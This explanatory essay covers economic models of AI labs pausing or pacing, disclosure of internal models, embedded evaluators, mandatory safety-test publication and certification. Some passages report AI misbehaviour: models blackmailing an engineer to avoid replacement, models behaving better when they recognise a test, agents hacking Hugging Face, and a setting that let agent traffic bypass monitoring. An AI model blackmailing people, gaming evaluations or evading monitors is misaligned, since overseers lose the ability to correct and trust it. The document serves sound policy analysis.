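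## A mutual slowdown and how quickly each side sees the other stop

A developer that would like to pause may keep going because it expects its rival to keep going. It might stop if it could count on the rival to notice the pause and follow. This possibility is the strongest argument for openness between developers. Publicity could raise risk in the one-shot race covered earlier, where neither side could respond to the other's moves. When developers can respond, hiding a pause may be more dangerous than revealing it.

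*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with remarks from the World Economic Forum that January. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh study when developers might stop without such an agreement.

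### Stopping in full view

Two developers advance at the same speed until each stops for good. A disaster would permanently end the profits of both. The risk comes only from pushing the most advanced technology further, as if disaster would strike once that technology crossed an unknown threshold. If both developers stop, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have already built.

Four numbers describe the paper's main example. Taking a year as the unit of time, they are:

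- α = 0.5, the rate at which a developer's profit grows through its own progress
- β = 0.25, the rate at which its profit shrinks through its rival's progress
- λ = 1, the rate at which disaster arrives while either developer is still advancing, which means an average wait of one year
- r = 0.1, the discount rate, which makes profit a year from now worth about 10% less than profit today

Suppose instead that λ starts at 0.125 and doubles every year. For a developer whose rival has already stopped, a little more work raises all future profits at the rate α but puts them at risk at the rate λ. The developer therefore stops once λ reaches α, which happens after two years. If both developers are still active at that point and one stops, the other sees this and has no reason to continue alone. Each knows that its own stop will end the race, so neither goes further. Fudenberg and Koh prove that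 developers who observe each other perfectly never continue past this threshold in any equilibrium. The argument extends to more than two developers.

Even with perfect openness, the developers stop later than they would if they decided together. When both advance, each one's profit grows at only α − β, or 0.25, so a binding agreement would stop them after one year, when the chance that disaster has struck is about 17%. Acting separately, they stop after two years, when the chance is 42%. Even under the agreement, the developers count a disaster only as lost profit, so a developer that cared about harm to everyone else would stop sooner.

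### When news travels slowly

With λ back at 1, which is above α, each developer would stop at once if it knew the other had stopped. Suppose news of a stop reaches the rival after a random delay that averages 1/ω years, where ω is the news rate. Until the rival hears, it keeps advancing and takes business from the developer that stopped, and the danger continues.

The payoffs below are multiples of a developer's current annual profit. If both stop now, each gets 1/r, or 10. If both race forever, each gets 1/(r + λ − α + β), or 1.18. A developer that stops without its rival ever finding out gets 1/(r + λ + β), or 0.74. If the rival will stop when the news arrives, then

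value of stopping first = 0.74 + 9.26 × ω / (ω + 1.35)

This equals the value of racing forever when ω is rα/(λ − α + β), or 1/15. Below that rate, racing forever is an equilibrium, because a developer that expects its rival to race until the rival sees it stop does better by racing too. If both race forever, disaster is certain to happen eventually. Stopping together immediately is also an equilibrium, so the developers won't necessarily race forever. Above 1/15, both developers stop in finite time in every equilibrium.

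A rate of 1/15 means an average delay of 15 years, while disaster takes one year on average. News of a stop would have only a one-in-sixteen chance of arriving before the disaster. Stopping is still the better choice, because a safe future is worth more than eight times as much as the race. Two developers that trust each other to act sensibly therefore need very little transparency in this example. Less patient developers would need more. With a discount rate of 0.3, racing forever could sustain itself whenever the average delay exceeded five years.

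Learning sooner that the other side has stopped also shortens the standoff over who stops first. The developer that stops second ends up slightly ahead, so each wants the other to stop first. At ω = 10, an average delay of about five weeks, stopping second yields a payoff roughly 0.6 higher than stopping first. Continued racing lowers each developer's payoff by 7.5 per year, so neither gains by holding out for long. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under certain conditions on profits and risk, the expected overshoot past the threshold shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

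### Waiting for proof

Trust matters more than how quickly each developer sees the other stop. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each developer may be a "crazy" type that never stops, whatever it sees. They express trust as the odds that a rival is rational, so odds of 0.09 mean about an 8% chance.

At these odds, a rational developer has four options. It can stop on an agreed date, when a rational rival would stop too. It can let that date pass and stop only after confirming that the rival has stopped. It can stop first and hope that the rival is rational and follows. Or it can race forever. The table gives the expected value of each.

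| Average news delay | Stop on the agreed date | Wait for confirmation | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 years (ω = 0.3) | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 year (ω = 1) | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months (ω = 2) | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

If each side takes 3.3 years to see that the other has stopped, agreeing on a date to stop can work. Waiting for confirmation would protect a developer from stopping alone, but if the rival did stop, the developer would probably race through years of danger before finding out.

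A developer loses less by waiting when it can learn sooner that its rival has stopped. Once ω rises above about 0.43, which corresponds to a delay of a little over two years, each developer does better by letting the date pass and watching what the other does. Neither then stops, so every equilibrium is a race to disaster, even if both developers are in fact rational.

News has to become much faster before it helps again. Once ω exceeds about 1.79, which means a delay of less than seven months, a rational rival would follow so soon that stopping first beats racing forever. One developer can then stop first and the other can follow once it has proof, but this is not guaranteed. The paper's upper limit on the chance that two rational developers race forever is the square of a ratio. The ratio is the odds of a rival being rational at which stopping first becomes worthwhile, divided by the actual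 odds. At ω = 2 the limit is 90%, and even instant news lowers it only to 30%. If each developer instead gave its rival an even chance of being rational, the limit at ω = 2 would be below 1%.

In this example, the reversal happens only within a narrow range of distrust, when the chance that the rival is rational is between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, stopping first becomes worthwhile before waiting can spoil the agreed date. Below about 5%, even instant news is not enough.

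An 8% chance of being willing to stop seems far too pessimistic for a single rival, but less so for an industry. If a developer has four rivals, each with a 54% chance of being willing to stop, the chance that all four are willing is only 8.5%. The two-developer formulas don't carry over exactly, but one holdout that keeps advancing the technology is enough for the danger to continue. A holdout that is a year behind is less of a problem. If disaster depends on crossing an unknown threshold, the holdout must first make a year's worth of progress that others have already made safely.

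### A rival that sees less danger

A rational rival may keep going if its estimate of the disaster rate is low enough. Suppose it puts the rate at 0.4 while the other developer puts it at 1. Since 0.4 is below α, the rival would rather advance even after seeing the other stop. It would behave exactly like the type that never stops, and faster news of the pause would not help.

A mutual slowdown probably needs developers to publish both their safety findings, which might persuade a rival that the danger is real, and their pauses, which show the rival that they have stopped. A pause could also be evidence of the danger, because a developer gives up profit by stopping, but a rival might suspect that the developer had simply run into technical trouble.

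Agreement about the danger would not always be enough either. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a catastrophe harms both players, so this harm cancels out when they decide whether to move first. As the danger grows, they deploy at an expected loss in a wider range of cases. The crucial difference from *Racing to Ruin* seems to be whether restraint by both sides can remove the danger. If somebody will deploy the technology anyway, a developer has little to gain by holding back.

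Fudenberg and Koh consider a similar problem in which the danger persists after everyone stops, for example because existing models remain dangerous. Stopping then saves a developer only from further increases in risk. If λ stayed at 1 whether or not the developers stopped, they would never stop, however closely they watched each other.

### A lead built in secret

Developers can also slow down without stopping. In September 2026, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means developing AI capabilities more slowly so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin argued that the industry's competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely.

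Fudenberg and Koh study this kind of slowdown in their second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two developers each choose a speed at every moment, from a full pause to a maximum of 1. A safety threshold, which stands for the progress of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable developer gets ahead of this threshold. Racing means going at full speed, and pacing means keeping level with the threshold.

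A slowdown by one side alone can be a mistake. In one of the paper's examples, a developer with a small lead can pace until its rival catches up, then race again. If the rival races throughout, this plan is worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's initial profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. The same initial slowdown is worthwhile if the rival will pace once it has caught up.

The paper then separates what a developer has built internally from what it has released. A rival sees a new capability only after a deployment lag, L. A cheater that races during the lag builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond, and keeps that lead if the rival then races too.

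How much the lag matters depends on the effective hazard, the constant disaster rate that would make racing worth as much as it is under the actual, changing rate. Proposition 4 gives three conditions:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing fails at every lag, because both developers would rather race together than pace together.
- If it is at or above that level but the disaster rate never reaches (1 − g)α, pacing can last only if the lag is no longer than some maximum. Each developer paces as long as it sees the other pacing, and races if it sees anything else.
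- If the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)α, pacing can last at any lag, because cheating would not pay even if the rival never responded.

A numerical version keeps α at 0.5 and β at 0.25, sets g at 0.5, and holds the disaster rate constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. The discount rate is 0.3, because it must exceed α − β in this model.

| Disaster rate per year when ahead of safety | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
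|---|---|
| Below 0.125 | None |
| 0.13 | 12 weeks |
| 0.15 | 14 months |
| 0.20 | 4.5 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any |

Small differences in the danger change the longest tolerable lag from weeks to years. Two developers that disagreed slightly about the risk could therefore disagree about whether a six-month lag was tolerable. Revealing internal progress helps most when the danger is just high enough to make pacing attractive. Even then, it makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because both developers racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

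The model assumes that internal capabilities create neither profit nor risk before deployment. Recent incidents contradict the assumption about risk. For example, the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were in internal testing. If secret work were dangerous from the start, cheating would be less attractive, because the cheater would face the danger before it earned anything. But its rival would also face a danger it couldn't see.

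### What developers could report about internal models

A developer that has really stopped wants its rival to know, so no law needs to require it to say so. But a developer still racing in secret could make the same announcement. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, rivals learned within a day that it had cancelled a release, but not whether it had slowed the underlying development work.

Credibility matters even in a race where developers choose only once. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the race model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues implies that if one company can convincingly commit to slower, safer development, its competitors should slow down too.

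*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report on the models they use for their own research and operations every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. The reports would cover the models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, including how long the models work without human direction, how they differ from the company's public models, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

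This would be fast enough for the examples above. If a developer stopped at a random moment between two reports 90 days apart, its rival would wait 45 days on average to read about it, which corresponds to an ω of about 8. The comparison is rough because the models use a different pattern of delays. The proposal's main weakness as a check on a slowdown is that outsiders can't easily verify the reports. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later expose them. In a race, the incentive could be much stronger, since a developer might gain a lasting lead from a false report.

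They also warn against publishing some of the facts most useful to a rival, and would share these only with regulators or with outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements. If a company revealed a large shift of computing power toward internal use, for example, its competitors might accelerate their own research. But a shift away from internal use might be the best evidence of a slowdown, and rivals would never see it. The summaries of internal risk that California and New York require are also confidential.

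A narrower rule could avoid this conflict by disclosing only that a developer has verifiably paused. In *Racing to Ruin*, rivals learn only that a developer has stopped, which is enough to make a willing rival follow. Without an announcement, rivals would go on assuming that the developer was advancing, but would not learn how fast or how far it had got. Such a rule would give rivals partial disclosure, based on confidential disclosure to whoever checked the pause.

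### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company with access similar to its own staff's, could do the checking. Fudenberg and Koh name them as one way to shorten the deployment lag. Amodei has committed Anthropic to hosting them continuously, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk assessors. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that Altman made a similar commitment for OpenAI, and that Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signaled general support.

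Two early visits give some idea of how deep such access has to go. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents. Changing a single setting relabeled an agent's traffic and let it bypass the monitoring entirely. An outsider reading Anthropic's documents would probably have missed this. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

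Evaluators who checked a pause would then have to tell rivals. Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of publication, which would differ greatly in what a rival learned:

| What evaluators publish | What a rival learns about a pause |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing |
| A notice of the review, with its purpose and dates | That somebody looked, but not what they found |
| A summary of findings, access and limitations | Whether the developer had stopped, if the review covered that |
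| A detailed report with evidence and reasoning | The same, with more reason to believe it and more about the developer's systems |

They recommend detailed reports at least every quarter so that readers can judge the evidence for themselves. For a pause, a summary might be better, because a rival that trusted the evaluators would not need the details, which could also reveal how close the race is.

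That trust depends on who controls publication. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep editorial control, with narrow rights for developers to redact sensitive material. They also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings, leaving only a notice that the review took place. A developer would be most tempted to use this clause when evaluators had caught it cheating. If reports normally appeared every quarter, rivals would notice a missing one and suspect cheating, but they could infer much less if reviews happened only when the developer chose.

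Amodei's proposal would let a company redact commercially sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavorable. The pace of a company's research is arguably commercially sensitive, so an agreement to verify a slowdown would have to bar companies from redacting it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, is an example of how these arrangements work across several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their internal models and answered a detailed questionnaire about capabilities, internal use and monitoring. METR did not need their approval to publish, but the public version left out some supporting context without marking each omission. It came out seven weeks after the end of the period it covered, well within the delays that the two models allow in most of the cases above. In the investigation at OpenAI, by contrast, the company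 could redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

None of this work was designed to measure how fast a company develops AI. Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with agent monitoring, security controls and model alignment, and mention checks on pacing commitments only as a possible later use. Such checks would first require a definition of a pause. An evaluator could probably confirm that a company had stopped its largest training runs, but it would be harder to confirm that its researchers, and the AI agents working for them, had stopped finding methods that would make the next run more productive.

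Evaluators also reveal nothing about companies that don't admit them. Anthropic and OpenAI could use evaluators to show each other that they had stopped, but each would still have to guess what the rest of the industry was doing.

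## A duty to publish safety tests and its effect on testing

When a developer releases an AI model, it usually publishes a safety report, called a system card or model card, that describes the tests it ran and their results. A legal duty to publish gives outsiders more information about the tests that developers run. But it can also reduce the number of tests, because a developer can avoid having to publish a result by not running the test.

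### A test that pays only in private

Suppose a model has a serious hazard with probability 0.2. A test that would reveal the hazard costs 0.4. Fixing a known hazard costs the developer 5 and saves it 8, so finding one is worth 3. If the result stays confidential, testing is worth

0.2 × 3 − 0.4 = 0.2

Now suppose that the developer must publish the result, and that publishing a hazard costs it 6 in lost business, even after a repair. Testing is then worth

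0.2 × (3 − 6) − 0.4 = −1.0

The developer skips the test, and one release in five goes out with a hazard that a test would have caught.

Confidentiality solves the problem only if it is reliable. If a confidential result leaks with probability w, and a leak also costs 6, testing is worth 0.2 − 1.2w, so the developer stops testing once more than one result in six leaks. Lee's *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk* finds a similar effect among sellers who must pay for harm that nobody could have foreseen. These sellers may test too little because they fear that a whistle-blower will leak a bad result. They also have a reason to test too much in secret, so that they can drop or repair a harmful product before the public notices.

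A duty to publish also changes which developers test. Developers often have some idea before testing of how likely they are to find a hazard:

| Developer's own estimate of the chance of a hazard | Value of a confidential test | Value of a published test | Penalty needed to make it test and publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.25 | −0.55 | 0.55 |
| 20% | 0.20 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.10 | −1.90 | 1.90 |

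The developer with the most safety problems to find has the strongest reason to test when results are confidential, but the weakest when it must publish them. If customers or regulators penalize every untested release by 1.0, the first two developers test, but the third skips testing and accepts the penalty.

A regulator could instead require the test and check that it happened. If inspectors examined one release in four, the fine for skipping the test would have to be at least 4 to deter the developer with a 20% chance of a hazard. The inspectors would also have to judge the quality of the test. A superficial test that costs 0.05 and catches a tenth of hazards reduces that developer's payoff by only 0.11, compared with 1.0 for the real one, so the developer will run the superficial test if the rule requires only "a test".

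Older safety rules show how narrow a required test can be. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, note that American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and need not test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame, but not whether its smoke is toxic. Polinsky and Shavell add that if regulators could control testing perfectly, they should also require companies to disclose everything they know. In practice, regulators know too little about products to control testing that well.

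### How customers treat an untested model

The example assumes that customers barely react when a developer skips the test. Suppose they would pay 10 for a model with a clean result and 4 for one with a published hazard. If they know the chance of a hazard is 20%, they should pay 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 for a model they know is untested. That is 1.2 less than they would pay for a model with a clean result, which exceeds the gap of 1.0 needed to make the developer test. A duty to publish therefore stops this developer from testing only if customers treat an untested model almost as well as one that has passed.

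An episode from 2025 suggests that the public may do this. In May, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a staged scenario in which the model learned that a new system would replace it. In one version, it tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs, and the result made headlines around the world. A month later, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which put 16 models from several developers through similar scenarios. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The bad publicity had gone to the company that looked for the problem and published what it found, and anyone who had switched to a competitor because of the first report would have gained little safety on this measure.

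A duty to publish can also discourage testing. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. The reasoning is easiest to follow when testing is free and the developer can't fix what it finds. With no duty, customers suspect that a silent developer has tested its model and is hiding the result, so they pay only 4. The developer therefore tests and publishes, which is the unraveling described earlier. With a duty that the state can enforce, customers can infer that a silent developer hasn't tested, so they pay 8.8. Testing would also bring in 8.8 on average, so a developer that is even slightly risk-averse won't test.

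### When silence is better for customers

Sellers who are allowed to hide bad results can also test too much. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell 1994) distinguishes information that raises a good's value from foreknowledge, which only reveals that value earlier. A seller who can hide bad news profits from foreknowledge partly at the buyer's expense, as the informed trader did in Hirshleifer's corn market. In Shavell's model, the incentive to acquire information is therefore too strong when disclosure is voluntary, and requiring sellers to disclose is desirable.

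That conclusion depends on what the seller knows before investigating. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that if sellers already know more than buyers at that point, mandatory disclosure no longer gives the ideal outcome, and voluntary disclosure is sometimes the better rule. AI developers probably do know more than buyers before they run safety tests, since they watch a model throughout its training.

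Polinsky and Shavell reach a mixed result even when companies start out knowing no more than their customers. In their model, each company sells a different product and can pay to learn how much harm that product will do. Customers can't see whether a silent company has tested, so unraveling stops partway, as in the earlier example with unaudited developers.

A safety test is more valuable to a company that can choose whether to publish the result. The company can hide a bad result, or publish a good one to escape the suspicion that falls on silent companies. More companies therefore test than would under a duty to publish. Customers then see more good results, but fewer of the bad results that companies already have.

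Either effect can be larger. Suppose ten customers value a product at amounts spread evenly between 0 and 10, before allowing for harm. The product costs nothing to make, and each buyer can expect harm of either 2 or 7. Half of all developers can test their product at a cost of 1.1, and the other half can't afford to test. Total benefit means the value customers get from the product, minus harm and the cost of testing, averaged over all developers.

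| Share of products with low harm | Duty to publish | Free to stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Nobody tests; total benefit 6.00 | Half test; total benefit 6.12 |
| 80% | Nobody tests; total benefit 18.38 | Half test; total benefit 18.08 |

Under a duty to publish, a test is worth 1.0 to the developer in both rows, just under its cost. When silence is allowed, it is worth 2.6 in the first row and 4.8 in the second. In the first row, a good result is rare and persuades many more customers to buy, which makes the extra tests worthwhile. In the second, most products are safe, so a good result changes little. But developers can stay silent about the few products that customers should avoid, and customers become suspicious of developers that haven't tested.

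A hazard present in only one AI model in five resembles the case in the second row, where the duty to publish does better even though it stops all testing. However, companies in this theoretical model can't fix the hazards they find. If they could, each skipped test might also leave a hazard unfixed, and confidentiality would look better. Reporting results confidentially to a regulator may avoid the trade-off, because developers would still have a reason to test and someone outside the company would know the results.

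Polinsky and Shavell explain that companies may test too little under a duty to publish because customers keep part of the benefit of better information. When demand is a straight line, as in the example, a published test is worth half as much to the company as to society. A subsidy for testing would address this gap directly.

### Making developers pay for harm

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers who know they will be fully compensated have no reason to care about test results. Polinsky and Shavell show that a duty to publish then makes no difference. In the opening example, the lost business of 6 would disappear and the developer would test. Under negligence, a company pays only if it was careless. Companies in the model take the required care and pay nothing, so customers bear the harm themselves, and a duty to publish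 can again discourage testing.

Strict liability can even give a company a reason to publish bad news. If customers can reduce the harm by using a product carefully, and lose compensation if they don't, the company wants them to know the risk. An AI developer in this position might tell customers that its agent sometimes exceeds its instructions, so that they limit the agent's access.

But a company can't compensate the victims of a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. Poggi and Strulovici (2020), in *Liability Design with Information Acquisition*, study companies in this position, which pay a penalty only if damage occurs. They show that the penalty can depend entirely on the evidence a company gathered before launch. Under such a penalty, companies that think their product is riskier investigate more, whereas the duty to publish had the opposite effect in the opening example. They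 still investigate less than would be best for society.

Suppose that, in that example, an unfixed hazard causes an accident half the time. Then 10% of untested releases would lead to an accident, so charging the developer an extra 10 after an accident if it hadn't tested would be enough to make it test and publish. The rarer accidents are, the larger this payment would have to be, until the developer could no longer afford it.

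In *Uncertain product risk, information acquisition, and product liability*, Friehe and Schulte add a regulator who must approve the product. A company that is not fully liable may then investigate the risk too little, but a company may also investigate too much, whether or not it is fully liable. The evidence on liability in practice is mixed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites studies in which greater liability had little or no effect on product safety.

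Penalties for concealment can also reduce disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, analyzes a seller who owes damages for withholding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often when damages are higher or when buyers are more likely to detect the withholding. This is probably because buyers will pay a silent seller more if they might collect damages later.

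In Europe, a confidential test may become evidence in court. The EU's new product liability rules cover AI systems and let courts order companies to disclose documents, including test reports, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026). Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and courts must consider the protection of trade secrets. Freshfields' *The disclosure obligation under the new Product Liability Directive* (2026) calls the directive controversial and advises companies on how to reduce the risk of revealing sensitive information. Germany has until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law. A developer that expects lawsuits might test less to leave less evidence, or test more to show that it took care.

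### Evidence from pollution audits

Environmental regulators have long worried that companies will not look for their own violations if the findings can be used against them. Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced fines for companies that find, promptly report and correct their own violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared the violations reported under this policy with those the agency itself found. The typical self-reported violation was relatively minor, and more likely to involve paperwork than emissions.

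The protection brought in reports, but few were about the most important problems. The comparison can't show whether companies avoided looking for serious violations or found them and didn't report them. Companies also didn't get full confidentiality, because they had to tell the agency what they had found.

A randomized experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides stronger evidence about checking. Plants there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 plants over two years. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements.

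Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. The experiment did not vary whether the public saw the results, so it doesn't show whether confidentiality helps. But it shows that a regulator can get companies to take more care without publicity if the testers don't depend on the companies they test. AI developers mostly test their own models or choose the outside testers.

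### Late and missing reports

Several AI developers released models in 2025 without a safety report. Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, describing that release as experimental, and published a short model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

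These gaps don't prove that the developers skipped tests. Google said it had already tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for safety. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had evaluated Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities but had not yet published the results. If both statements are accurate, the companies had information that the public lacked, which is a different problem from the one in the opening example.

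Companies can also cut back on testing while they continue to publish reports. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. A system card can list as many tests as before even if testers had much less time to find something unexpected. That month, OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its safety framework. This was closer to a cut in testing, although the company said it would deal with the risk in other ways. Competition and the cost of testing could explain both changes, so neither change shows that publication was the cause.

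California's SB 53 has since made reporting a legal duty for large developers. They can no longer release a model above the law's computing threshold and publish its safety report weeks later. But the law leaves the choice of tests to each developer's framework, so a developer that wants to know less can promise fewer tests in the framework's next version.

Counting the tests in published reports would be a poor way to measure the law's effect. The count could rise because a developer started publishing tests it had always run, or fall because it wrote a shorter report. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has the same limitation, because it scores AI companies on how much they disclose, not how much they test. Its average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers had also changed the criteria and the companies. The EU's AI Office is better placed to measure the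 law's effect, because the Model Reports it receives are much fuller than what the public sees.

### What a result means

The argument so far depends on everyone understanding a test result in the same way. But developers write many of their own tests, and similar-looking scores can mean different things. Suppose two developers measure how often their models refuse dangerous requests. The first model refuses 99% of easy requests and 80% of hard ones, while the second is safer on both kinds, refusing 99.5% and 90%. If easy requests make up 90% of the first developer's test but only half of the second's, the first model gets the higher published score, about 97% compared with 95%.

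When two developers publish scores from tests they chose themselves, readers who compare the scores will penalize the developer that chose the harder test. A duty to publish scores therefore gives both developers a reason to make their tests easier. Requiring a common test would make the scores comparable, but developers could then train their models to do well on that specific test.

Selective reporting creates a similar problem. If a safe model has a 10% chance of looking bad on any one test by chance, a developer that runs ten tests and publishes them all will show at least one bad result 65% of the time. A less open developer can run the same ten tests and publish only the best eight. Readers who don't know how many tests each developer ran will probably think the second developer's model is safer.

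Some models also behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was being evaluated. These statements may not reflect what the model actually believed, but the gap is large enough to make a test that finds no misbehavior hard to interpret.

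If a hazardous model in the opening example recognizes the test 90% of the time and then behaves well, a clean result lowers the chance of a hazard only from 20% to about 18%. The developer also has less reason to test, even confidentially, because it finds fewer hazards to fix. Once the model recognizes more than a third of tests, a confidential test is no longer worth its cost of 0.4. Developers could publish how often a model said it was being tested, which would help readers judge a clean result, but a model may recognize a test without saying so.

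## Pass-or-fail results in place of full scores

A safety certificate gives customers less information than a full score does, but it can make a developer work harder. Safety usually comes in many degrees, and a pass mark can then make a developer's whole reward depend on reaching one demanding level. However, Boleslavsky and Kim proved that full disclosure gives the strongest incentive when a system can only be safe or unsafe.

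### How a pass mark raises effort

Suppose a developer chooses a safety level q, which costs it q²/(2k). Here k measures the developer's skill at safety work, so a higher k makes any given level cheaper to reach. Customers pay a price equal to what they believe q to be.

With full scores, customers see the safety level q and pay q. An extra unit of safety adds 1 to revenue and q/k to costs, so the developer stops at q = k. With k = 0.4, it chooses q = 0.4, spends 0.2 and makes a profit of 0.2.

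Now suppose that a certifier announces only whether q is at least 0.8. A developer that falls short gets nothing for having tried, so customers assume that a system without a certificate has a q of zero, and pay nothing for it. A developer that passes gets nothing for going further, so customers pay 0.8 for a system with a certificate. Reaching the bar also costs 0.8, so the developer just breaks even. The highest bar that a developer will meet is 2k, twice the level it would choose under full scores. (A certifier would set the bar slightly lower to give the developer a definite reason to comply.)

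Under either rule, customers can work out exactly how safe the system is, but the certificate penalizes a developer more for making the system slightly less safe. A developer that cuts q from 0.8 to 0.7 loses 0.1 in revenue with full scores and all 0.8 with the certificate.

If safety mattered only to customers, the certificate would be wasteful, because raising q from 0.4 to 0.8 costs an extra 0.6 and is worth only 0.4 to them. The certificate makes sense if safety also protects other people. If each unit is worth as much to them as to customers, the best level overall is exactly 0.8.

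The certificate works only if developers do badly without one. If a developer without a certificate can still earn 0.1, perhaps from customers who ignore certificates, the highest workable bar falls to about 0.68. If it can earn 0.2, no bar above 0.4 works, and the certificate has no advantage over full scores. The penalty for failing is clearest when the reward is being chosen, as with a government contract or permission to release a model. Augias and Perez-Richet (2023) study such rewards in *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms* and find that a pass-fail rule is best, even though selecting people partly at random also encourages them to invest.

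### Where to set the bar

Suppose there is also a weaker developer, with k = 0.2. With full scores, the weaker developer's safety level is 0.2 and the stronger one's is 0.4. The weaker developer can't reach a pass-or-fail bar at 0.8, so its level falls to 0, while the stronger one's rises to 0.8. With the bar at 0.4, both developers choose 0.4.

Both bars produce an average of 0.4, compared with 0.3 for full scores. If harm depends on the average developer, the high bar is better whenever strong developers outnumber weak ones. If one bad system can cause a catastrophe, the weakest developer matters most, and the low bar is much better. The high bar is less dangerous if a system that fails has to stay off the market, but a developer might still use it internally.

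A third developer with k = 0.6 shows what else a certifier could publish:

| What the certifier publishes | k = 0.2 | k = 0.4 | k = 0.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scores | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Pass or fail, with a bar at 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Exact scores from 0.4 up, otherwise "fail" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.47 |
| Pass or fail, with a bar at 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
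| Two grades, with bars at 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.53 |

A pass mark of 0.4 makes the strongest developer do less than it would under full scores, because nobody rewards it for exceeding the mark. Publishing exact scores above the pass mark solves this problem, and in this model every developer provides at least as much safety as it would under a simple pass mark at the same level. Two grades do even better, since they match the highest average while still motivating the weakest developer.

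However, the certifier could choose those two grades only because it knew what each developer could do. Without that knowledge, an extra bar will make some developers work harder to reach it and others settle for the level below. *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (Xiao, 2024) shows that these gains and losses cancel out when developers' abilities are evenly spread, so an extra bar helps only where the more able developers are more common.

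*Optimal Quality Certification* (Zapechelnyuk, 2020) found that pass-fail rules and quality assurance, which keeps products below a minimum standard off the market, are optimal under standard assumptions. This is one reason to keep certification simple. According to Xiao, the choice of rule depends on how abilities are distributed. If abilities cluster around a single most common level and become rarer on either side, the best rule that doesn't involve chance is to publish exact scores above a single bar. If developers become more common as ability rises, a pass mark does equally well. If they become rarer as ability rises, the bar should be low enough for everyone to reach.

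For example, if k is spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6, full scores produce an average safety level of 0.40. Reporting exact scores only above a bar of 0.4 raises the average to 0.45. A pass mark of 0.6 also raises it to 0.45, although a quarter of developers give up.

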